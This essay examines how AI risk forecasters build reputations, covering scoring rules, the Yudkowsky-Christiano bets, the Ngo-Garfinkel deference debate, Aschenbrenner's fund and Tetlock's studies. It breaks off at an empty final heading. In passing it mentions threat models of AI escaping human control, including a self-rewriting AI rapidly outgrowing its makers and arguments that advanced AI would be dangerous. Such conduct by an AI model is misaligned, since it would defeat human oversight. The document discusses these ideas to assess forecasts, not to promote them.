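# How AI risk forecasters gain and lose credibility after memorable predictions

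## How AI forecasts are made, scored and turned into reputations

AI researchers, philosophers, bloggers and competitive forecasters try to predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability, what will happen to economies and governments along the way, and how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. A few of these people have become much more influential than the rest, often because a single prediction came true.

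Daniel Kokotajlo is a recent example. His 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described how AI would develop over the next five years. In 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit he founded, published *AI 2027*, a longer story in which AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write it, opened *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) by saying of Kokotajlo's earlier post: "He got it all right." He then added "Okay, not literally all" and listed the exceptions. American restrictions on chip exports to China arrived in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted them for mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted. The expected rise in AI propaganda had not come, and the period from mid-2025 to the end of 2026 was still in the future.

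Kokotajlo's essay has become a *salient hit*, a successful prediction that many people remember and cite as a reason to trust its author. The AI Futures Project still lists it among his credentials, as a forecast that "held up well". A *track record*, by contrast, is all the checkable predictions a person has made, including the misses. Alexander could also cite a scored record, since Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland ranked first at the time in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Alexander mentioned this further down, in the list of team members.

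### Why reputation matters so much here

The AI questions that people care about most have no answer yet, so readers cannot check who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the political scientist Philip Tetlock, asked 169 domain experts and proven forecasters for predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch comes due in 2030. The estimates of existential risk run to 2100, and nobody could score them if humanity went extinct.

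The arguments are also hard for outsiders to check, because they mix machine learning with economics and fairly abstract reasoning about how goal-directed systems behave, and few outsiders have the months needed to work through them. Most people therefore rely to some degree on *deference*, moving their beliefs towards someone's view because that person holds it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, called this reasonable for newcomers in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He also worried about cascades, in which people defer to others who are also deferring, so that one person's opinion looks like the opinion of many.

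Meanwhile, funders have to decide what to fund, journalists whom to quote and officials whom to consult, long before forecasts about 2100 can be checked. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025), began funding AI safety work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when there was almost nothing to grade forecasters on.

### Being heard, being believed and being hired

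"Credibility" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about it often misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind. Others may consider a forecaster's idea, adopt the forecaster's number on a particular question, or give the forecaster money or a job.

There is a dispute about how much weight Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On April 1, 2022, he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the problem of keeping advanced AI under control (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Garfinkel wrote a post largely in response, arguing that people should give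 Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that deference, at least for big-picture forecasts, is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that by this standard Yudkowsky had earned more of it than almost anyone. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities was a separate question, and that it matters in practice whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

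Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, then worked out how the number would affect a funder's budget. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be something like 99.99%. A funder who believes that should value work against extinction from pandemics at a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without AI risk, since the work only matters if AI doesn't cause doom. A funder who puts the risk below 50% should count more than half the value. Ngo answered that nobody should take a single number from a worldview like this. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do very little about AI risk, and a funder who adopted the first belief without the second would end up with a plan that neither of them would endorse. This objection seems right to methodical funders, but it is inconvenient for everyone else because it makes partial deference much harder to do well.

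Appointments often depend entirely on things other than forecasts. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on testing AI models. The foundation cited that experience and his technical judgment, and mentioned no forecasts. It is less clear whether forecasting helped Kokotajlo get his job at OpenAI, which hired him about a year after his essay. Alexander treats the hiring as a sign that others had noticed the essay, but the timing alone does not show that it got him the job.

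### Scoring a probability

The easiest kind of forecast to grade is a *probability forecast*, which attaches a number to an event that people will later be able to agree did or did not happen. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. Two scores are standard:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = y \log_2 p + (1 - y)\log_2 (1 - p)$$

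The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With base 2 the unit is the bit. (Many statisticians flip the sign and treat the log score as a penalty, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.)

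| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −6.64 |

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she states 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. This depends on the squaring. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between *p* and *y* as an example of an improper score. Under that score, she would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

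The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If a forecaster gives 99.99% instead of 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.98 to just under 1.00, while the log score drops from −6.6 to −13.3 bits. At 100%, the log score would be minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is, so choosing a score partly means choosing which mistakes matter. Some prominent people in this field state probabilities close to 1, so the choice of score could determine who ranks higher.

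The log score is also convenient because it adds up across questions, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. The probability that a forecaster gave to a series of independent outcomes is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. A lead of one bit means that one forecaster gave twice as much probability as the other to what happened.

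*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving every coin toss a 50% chance of heads.

Most of what researchers know about scored forecasters comes from tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year contest on geopolitical and economic questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, which won, and picked out its top 2% (*Asking Better Questions*, 2023). These were the original *superforecasters*. The term now covers people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on similar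 questions. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credited the win to training, incentives for rigorous thinking, elite teams and better ways of combining estimates, so individual talent was not the only cause.

A reader can learn little from a single score. The 70% forecaster who receives 0.49 may have given exactly the right probability and been unlucky. Marking her down for that alone would be *outcome bias*, or judging a forecast by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Psychologists have measured this bias in experiments. *Hindsight bias* is the related habit of seeing a past event as more predictable than it was. Ngo thought hindsight bias works against pioneers like Yudkowsky, because an argument everyone now knows no longer seems to have been hard to invent.

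### Dates, stories and bets

Much of the public argument about AI relies on forecasts that don't fit these formulas well. A *timeline* forecasts when AI will reach some level. People usually quote it as a median date, which the event is equally likely to come before or after. Ajeya Cotra wrote one of the best-known timelines at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She later led its technical AI safety programme and now studies loss-of-control risks at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

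A median date is hard to score on its own. Read as a probability forecast, "even odds by 2050" gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −1 whether or not the event happens by 2050. A grader can instead wait for the event and measure how many years off the median was, or collect many medians from one person and check whether about half the events happened before their median dates. A forecaster who publishes the whole spread of dates gives the grader much more information to score. The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, in effect applies the Brier score to the forecast probability that the event happens by each possible date, then adds up the results.

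A *scenario forecast* is a year-by-year story containing many linked predictions, most without stated probabilities. A grader can mark each claim as right, wrong, early or late, and report the share that came true, but can't calculate a Brier or log score or check calibration without probabilities. The grader also has to decide what counts as a separate claim and how much credit an easy one deserves. The more claims a scenario makes, the less likely it is that all of them are right. If a story makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. Readers should therefore expect even a good scenario to get some claims wrong, which makes a perfect record an unrealistic standard for judging one.

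The year in a scenario's title is not always its author's median forecast. While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. The story remained centered on 2027 because that was still his single most likely year. Alexander, who like others on the team had a later median, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Some scenarios are proposals rather than forecasts. The project's later *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what governments should do, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

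In a bet, two people commit in advance to different odds on the same question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. The stake was credit, measured in bits. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit on Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One commenter doubted at first that the announcement met the terms, but according to a later comment, a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

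Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the event unlikely. His Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while someone who gave it a 50% chance would have scored a better 0.25. A bet shows which of two people was closer, but both may still have been far off. It also requires a disagreement that will resolve soon enough. The two had looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, to give him a chance to make very surprising predictions, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. When they discussed betting on whether the economy would grow very fast before the end of the world, Christiano had to suggest paying out once the end looked close.

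In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 (2022) argued that to deserve prestige, a forecaster must register predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on what happened, give numerical probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out a fluke. A scenario without probabilities doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a single bet. Forecasters can become famous without meeting it, and their fame can then grow through what sociologists call the *Matthew effect*, the tendency of people who are already recognised to receive more credit for the same work. A well-known person can also draw attention to someone else. Alexander joined Kokotajlo on a podcast to promote *AI 2027* and wrote that he hoped his own celebrity would get people to listen to his co-author.

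People disagree about what a reader in this position should do. Some would trust those who made bold early predictions, because seeing something important before nearly everyone else is rare and takes a kind of judgment that routine questions don't test. Others would consider the complete record, because anyone who makes enough dramatic predictions will eventually get a memorable one right. Still others would judge the arguments rather than the person. Garfinkel's account suggests this is closer to what Yudkowsky has asked of his readers.

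## The case for trusting people who made bold early predictions

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, while Yudkowsky expected something close to business as usual until an abrupt end. Christiano thought that whoever understood AI better should forecast the near future better, so he offered to bet on almost anything, including how often measurable trends would break, where AI profits would come from and how far the AI company DeepMind was ahead of its rivals.

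Yudkowsky answered that Christiano didn't need a bet to earn a reputation. Both of them would predict the next few years mostly by extending straight lines, and they cared about different subjects. He thought Christiano should write down whatever seemed to him "bold and predictable about the next 5 years" and get credit for it later. He compared this to macroeconomics, where he believed he could state things that were obvious to him but contradicted popular opinion, and get credit when they came true even if nobody had argued the other side.

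He named two people who had earned credit by being bold and right. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) would work at all, and then that he could conquer the board game Go, which he did. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that simply making language models bigger would produce systems like GPT-2 and GPT-3, rather than running into diminishing returns. Yudkowsky also counted himself, for seeing early that advanced AI would matter and for coming off better than the economist Robin Hanson in a 2008 debate about how AI would develop. (Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of that debate fits the last decade better, because Hanson put more weight on computing power and data.)

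Hassabis and Amodei ran the projects that made their predictions come true, so their success also reflects engineering skill and money. Yudkowsky listed people he had noticed because they were right, so an equally bold founder who was wrong would not be on the list. Even so, someone who makes the right research bet twice, as Hassabis did, probably knows something about which research will succeed.

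Christiano said that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky were modest, and that if the two turned out to expect the same things over the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite those years as a success for his view. This seems right, and it means that a bold prediction counts in its author's favour only against people who expected something else.

A commenter in a related discussion argued that successes can count toward a person's credibility even when nobody can score them, and gave the example of Linus Pauling, a great chemist who later made bad arguments for very large doses of vitamin C. He stated neither his chemistry nor his vitamin claims as probabilities, but both are relevant to how far people should have trusted him. The commenter added that critics who dismiss Yudkowsky's unscored successes can't then cite his unscored failures.

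### Ngo's argument for forgiving overconfidence

Richard Ngo gave a fuller defence of pioneers in 2022, in the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in reply to Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's record. He claimed that the production of new ideas is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a handful of people produce most of the important ones. If so, Yudkowsky could differ from a typical researcher far more in originality than in calibration. Ngo thought that hindsight bias hides this difference in originality, as well as how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

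He then argued that almost all the researchers whose records look cleaner than Yudkowsky's owe this to never having made big claims, mostly because they couldn't come up with the early insights themselves. In his view, anyone who breaks new ground has to accept a mixed track record. If he is right, readers who rank people by their number of embarrassing errors will favour those who said least.

Ngo also pointed out that people may mean different things when they state a probability. Some give the number their own analysis produces, while others first adjust it towards the views of people they respect. The adjusted number will usually look better calibrated, but it contains less new information, and if everyone adjusts, people end up deferring to views that were themselves formed by deference. Yudkowsky seems to report his own analysis, so comparing his numbers with other people's adjusted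 ones may make him look more overconfident than he is.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and he did not conclude that readers should believe Yudkowsky's numbers. He proposed that they first correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected version of Yudkowsky's whole worldview a lot of weight, more than they give the view of a careful researcher who has made few new claims.

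The argument depends heavily on Yudkowsky having been right about the important things. Ngo's main evidence was that the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good) had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel wasn't convinced. This shift is weak evidence if many of the people who changed their minds were deferring to Yudkowsky, which was Garfinkel's original worry. It would be stronger evidence if most had been persuaded by the arguments or by events, but nobody in the thread tried to measure this.

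### Following advice instead of averaging beliefs

A month later, Ngo worked out the theory behind his comments in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He argued that someone who can't merge several people's views into one should judge each view by how good its advice is, and combine the actions the views recommend instead of averaging their probabilities.

His example is an applicant to MIT. One adviser thinks she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would be very happy there. To use invented numbers, suppose the first adviser gives her a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if she goes, and the second says 10% and 90%. Each adviser then gives her a 9% chance of ending up as a happy student, and both would tell her not to put much effort into the application. If she averages their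 answers to each question, she gets 50% for each, which makes a 25% chance of ending up as a happy student, higher than either adviser's estimate.

To avoid this, Ngo suggested treating worldviews like delegates in a parliament, with votes in proportion to how much one trusts them. In practice, a funder could set aside a share of its budget for each worldview and spend it on whatever looks best under that worldview.

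A person who follows the rule "don't believe extreme claims" will be right much more often than wrong, and would do well in a forecasting tournament. But if the rule fails even once or twice on something very important, the harm might exceed all the benefits of following it. Ngo therefore thought people should care more about whether someone's predictions were new and roughly right than about whether the probabilities were precise. However, most extreme claims are false, and acting on a false one can also be very harmful.

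Ngo's own standard is also hard to apply. He conceded that there is much less data on advice than on predictions, because people who receive advice about a dozen paths usually take only one. Someone can also make a brilliant prediction and have no useful advice. Ngo imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresaw that computing power would drive AI progress, but only because he thought everything was predetermined and individuals could change nothing. This person could offer a funder little help in deciding where to spend money.

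Rohin Shah, who was arguing with Ngo in the thread, tried to compare the options by scoring them out of ten, and Ngo replied with some scores of his own. The scores are guesses about how well each property of an expert predicts the benefit of listening to them.

| What to judge an expert by | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Shah) | How well it predicts future impact (Ngo) |
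|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right in direction |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely results of following past advice | 1 | 7 | No figure given |

Ngo and Shah agreed that being roughly right in direction matters more than calibration. They disagreed most about coherence. Ngo valued it because he thought the largest successes often require a strong and consistent view. Shah replied that nearly all the experts anyone would consider deferring to are coherent, so coherence doesn't help much in choosing among them. Ngo also found past advice easier to judge than Shah did, at least for Yudkowsky, whose main effect had been to get people working on technical alignment much earlier, which both men considered good.

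### When the exact probability matters

If a pioneer's numbers are unreliable, it matters how much depends on the numbers. Ngo thought very little did. He considered a hypothetical organisation that would help Yudkowsky get more research done, and assumed that its value rests mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as just another AI safety researcher, and assumes that the rest agree with Ngo, will use a figure of about 0.10. Another funder halves Yudkowsky's 90% to allow for overconfidence and then gives him 30% of the weight:

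$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

The organisation looks about twice as good to the second funder. Ngo said estimates of how much good an AI alignment grant will do are already so uncertain that a factor of two should very rarely change a funder's decision from no to yes.

The calculation is right, but the factor is small because everyone else gave Yudkowsky's claims a 10% chance. If they had given them 0.1%, the first funder's figure would be 0.001 and the second's about 0.136, more than a hundred times higher. Giving a pioneer extra weight makes little difference only when the rest of the field already takes the idea fairly seriously. This supports the general case for listening to pioneers early on, but it weakens the claim that their probabilities rarely matter.

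Shah also criticized the method by applying it to two global health charities, one that treats children for worms and one that gives poor people cash. If one person is 70% confident that the supporters of deworming are right and another is 50% confident, Ngo's approach would treat their disagreement as a factor of 1.4, but the amounts of good at stake could differ by far more. Shah thought a funder has to compare what two uses of the money would achieve, and that probabilities can greatly affect this comparison. His main example was the pandemic work whose value falls by a factor of 10,000 for a funder who accepts Yudkowsky's probability of doom.

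That 10,000 applies only to someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky's number. A funder who gives it 30% of the weight, and gives the other 70% to an estimate of 50%, would put the chance that AI does not cause doom at 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Pandemic work would then be worth 30% less than it is to someone who believes 50%. Raising Yudkowsky's weight from 30% to 60% would lower the chance of avoiding doom to about 20%, whereas changing his figure from 99.99% to 99% would barely affect it.

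Shah came to a similar position in the thread. Once Ngo explained that he wanted to divide resources between worldviews, Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer and agreed that most of his earlier calculations no longer applied. But he noted that reducing an expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves 20% of the resources. Ngo expected the practical effect to be smaller, because each worldview could trade influence over what it ranks as unimportant for influence over what it ranks as most important. Shah doubted this, since money is useful under every worldview and there is a fixed amount of it.

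Ngo's position is strongest for researchers choosing what to investigate and for funders comparing projects within AI safety. They mainly need to know which ideas might be important, and a pioneer with inflated probabilities can still tell them. Shah has the better argument when someone has to divide a fixed budget between AI and other causes. Probabilities also matter for plans that could backfire. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear policy, where people can argue that any available strategy might make war more likely. A factor of two in the probability can then determine whether a plan does more good than harm. Ngo answered that people working on alignment should avoid plans with such a narrow margin, but governments often can't.

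### Investment returns as evidence of foresight

Financial markets seem to offer the test that Yudkowsky wanted. Prices already reflect what most investors expect, so an investor can earn unusual returns from a forecast only by disagreeing with the market and being right.

The best-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published a long essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in 2024 and runs a hedge fund of the same name. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, wrote that the essay argued that the world hadn't come close to "pricing in" what AI was about to do. Fortune (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the essay a big achievement but said its ideas were not new. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's advantage was in explaining and acting on a view that others already held, so he is not quite the sort of pioneer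 Ngo had in mind.

Several of the essay's predictions came true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a list by the *New Yorker* writer Stephen Witt that includes spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and trouble for traditional software firms. The fund traded on these expectations. It bought shares in data centre builders such as CoreWeave and chipmakers such as Micron, and bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, according to The Free Press.

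The table combines Varun's return figures up to June 2026 with the third-quarter loss reported in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The last column shows the value over time of $100 invested at the start of April 2025.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July to September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
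| October to December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

The fund was still up 88.5% for 2026 at the end of September, before AI stocks fell further in October. The early investor had more than six times what she put in, while someone who joined at the start of July 2026 had lost nearly two thirds of their money. A lot of money was exposed to the July loss because the fund had grown so much by then. Varun estimates that loss at about $35 billion, the largest trading loss in history.

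In 2025, when Aschenbrenner's fund had about $1.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported that some people considered him a "rare genius" while others, including several former colleagues, considered him a "lucky novice". The returns since then don't fully settle the question, because the fund used *leverage*, meaning it invested borrowed money alongside its own. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the leverage at three to four times.

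Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, used a formula that the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly worked out in 1956 to estimate how fast a skilled investor could hope to grow. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, assumed very generously that an AI portfolio would beat cash by 40% a year, with volatility of 50%. The leverage that gives the fastest long-run growth is then

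$$\frac{0.40}{0.50^2} = 1.6$$

and the fund should grow by about 17% in a typical half-year. A return of 439% in a half-year would happen less than once a century. Brown concluded that Aschenbrenner needed luck, and that lucky people who bet too much are far more common than lucky people with real foresight.

More leverage makes extreme results less surprising, whether or not the investor is skilled. Under Brown's assumptions but with leverage of 3.5, a very skilled fund would have roughly an 8% chance of returning at least 439% in a given half-year. An unskilled fund, whose investments merely matched cash on average, would have roughly a 2% chance. So if the reported leverage applied throughout, the famous half-year was about three times as likely for a very skilled fund as for an unskilled one. That is some evidence of skill, but much less than the size of the return suggests. Brown's formula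 also implies that, at this leverage, even the very skilled fund would eventually lose everything.

Brown makes a similar point without the mathematics through a comparison with South Korea, where ordinary investors borrowed record amounts to buy shares in the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. The country's main stock index more than doubled in the year to June 22, 2026, then lost about a third of its value. Many of these investors had presumably never written at length about AI, but they held much the same position as the fund and had similar results.

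The crash is also weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's forecasts. On July 24 he told investors about the fund's 439% return and suggested adding money. Within a week, banks were demanding repayment and he had to sell much of the portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. Memory chip shares had fallen by about 30% as traders worried about heavy AI spending without clear returns, and rivals who had worked out what the fund owned bet against it. AI progress had not slowed down, and an investor with less borrowed money could have made the same forecasts and waited. Brown had studied the people who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, and found that they were in a similar position. Seeing the problem was easier than holding the bet, and some of them nearly went under before they were proved right.

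Outsiders also can't see which forecasts produced the profits. Fortune (2026) noted that the fund's public filings show only its purchases of US-listed stocks, not its bets against companies, derivatives or foreign investments. A good return could come from expecting AI to improve quickly, picking the right suppliers, or buying shortly before other investors became enthusiastic.

A fund can't profit from correctly forecasting human extinction, so its returns don't directly test anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. Aschenbrenner's returns don't yet test his more ambitious forecasts either, such as the prediction of "full-on superintelligence in 2028" in his latest letter to investors (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). His fund's gains so far have come largely from a more modest prediction, that AI companies would need far more chips and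 electricity than the market expected.

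## The case for counting every prediction, including the misses

Fame doesn't reveal how often people like Hassabis, Amodei and Aschenbrenner are wrong. To find out, someone has to collect many forecasts before the outcomes are known and then count all of them. Tetlock did this with political experts for about twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

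He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* puts the number of forecasts they made at 28,000, while Journal of Accountancy's *Signs of the Times* puts it at 82,361. Both figures are probably right. A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the larger figure is about three times the smaller, so it seems to count the probability assigned to each outcome separately.

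Experts were asked, for example, whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock then measured calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't.

The experts barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome one chance in three, which Tetlock called the "chimp". In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. They did no better in their own specialty than outside it. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, but a simple rule that recent trends would continue beat the experts, and statistical models did better still.

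The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes Tetlock as writing that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a stronger claim from a review by the critic Louis Menand, that the better known experts are, the less reliable their guesses are likely to be.

Tetlock traced much of this to how forecasters think. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many small ones and change their minds more easily. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Foxes were better on both calibration and discrimination.

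People who expected dramatic change did especially badly. Tetlock, in *The Problem with Punditry*, reported that "boomsters" gave 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time. "Doomsters" gave 70% to bleak ones, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, and 12% of those came true. If every doomster forecast had been exactly 70%, the average Brier score would be

$$0.12 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.88 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.44$$

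which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. These scenarios had nothing to do with AI, but the result is a reason to ask anyone who predicts disaster how their earlier predictions of disaster turned out.

### Objections to Tetlock's study, and what the tournaments added

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would consider dumb, and that experts would have done much better on questions where their field had a solid consensus. He concluded that the study shows overconfidence about controversial questions, not about a field's core findings. This is a fair defence of economists, but it doesn't help AI forecasters much, because there is hardly any consensus about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Robin Hanson replied in the comments that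 he hoped someone would test Caplan's idea, and that the main lesson was to measure accuracy more.

Many experts defended their misses as near misses, though almost none offered the same excuse to people who had wrongly predicted that something would happen. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for such excuses, and the hedgehogs still scored worse. Some hedgehogs said their ideas would be proved right in the long run, but their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right.

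Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts about the chance that Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When he split the outcomes into detailed stories involving elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes, who could imagine how almost any story might happen. Scenario forecasts like *AI 2027* may mislead readers in the same way, since a detailed story can make an outcome feel more likely than it is.

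Tetlock said the larger tournaments that IARPA started in 2011 showed that it is possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent, which his earlier work had not found. Complete records can therefore identify people worth listening to as well as embarrass pundits. The Forecasting Research Institute later took the same approach to extinction risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Tetlock also gave political experts credit for posing good questions and imagining possible futures. This fits Ngo's view that innovative thinkers are valuable even when their forecasts are poor, but it is also a reason not to adopt those forecasts. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Averaging only helps when forecasters make different errors, so it won't help with people who all defer to the same pioneer.

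### Garfinkel's list of misses

Ben Garfinkel applied this approach to one person in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists from the AI risk community and come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. He decided to write about it after the "death with dignity" post. He worried that people who overestimated the risk from AI would neglect other dangers and suffer needless anxiety, and that outsiders would see the community as irrational or even threatening. He also saw a small chance that someone would do something drastic and harmful. He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

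Garfinkel took the strong reaction to "death with dignity" as evidence of deference, because the post contained few new arguments. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Another commenter doubted that many readers had read it all.

The post gave six examples:

- **Nanotechnology.** In an essay he last revised in 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to lead to human extinction unless superintelligent AI came first.
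- **Building AI himself.** In 2001 his institute expected its own final-stage AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also promoted Flare, a new programming language for the purpose, as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could.
- **Sudden takeoff.** In his 2008 debate with Hanson he described a small team making a few deep discoveries and producing an AI that rewrites itself and quickly becomes vastly more powerful.
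- **Early arguments for AI risk.** By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments then had too many gaps to support such a number, partly because they relied on a sudden takeoff.
- **Coherence arguments.** These start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some quantity. Yudkowsky used this kind of argument to explain why advanced AI would be dangerous. Rohin Shah objected that the theorem alone says very little about how an AI will behave, since almost any behaviour maximises something.
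- **Not admitting the record.** Garfinkel had found no sign that Yudkowsky had taken these mistakes into account in his later forecasts.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad even when the writer admits it. He defended it here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions, so readers had heard the other side.

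### How well the examples hold up

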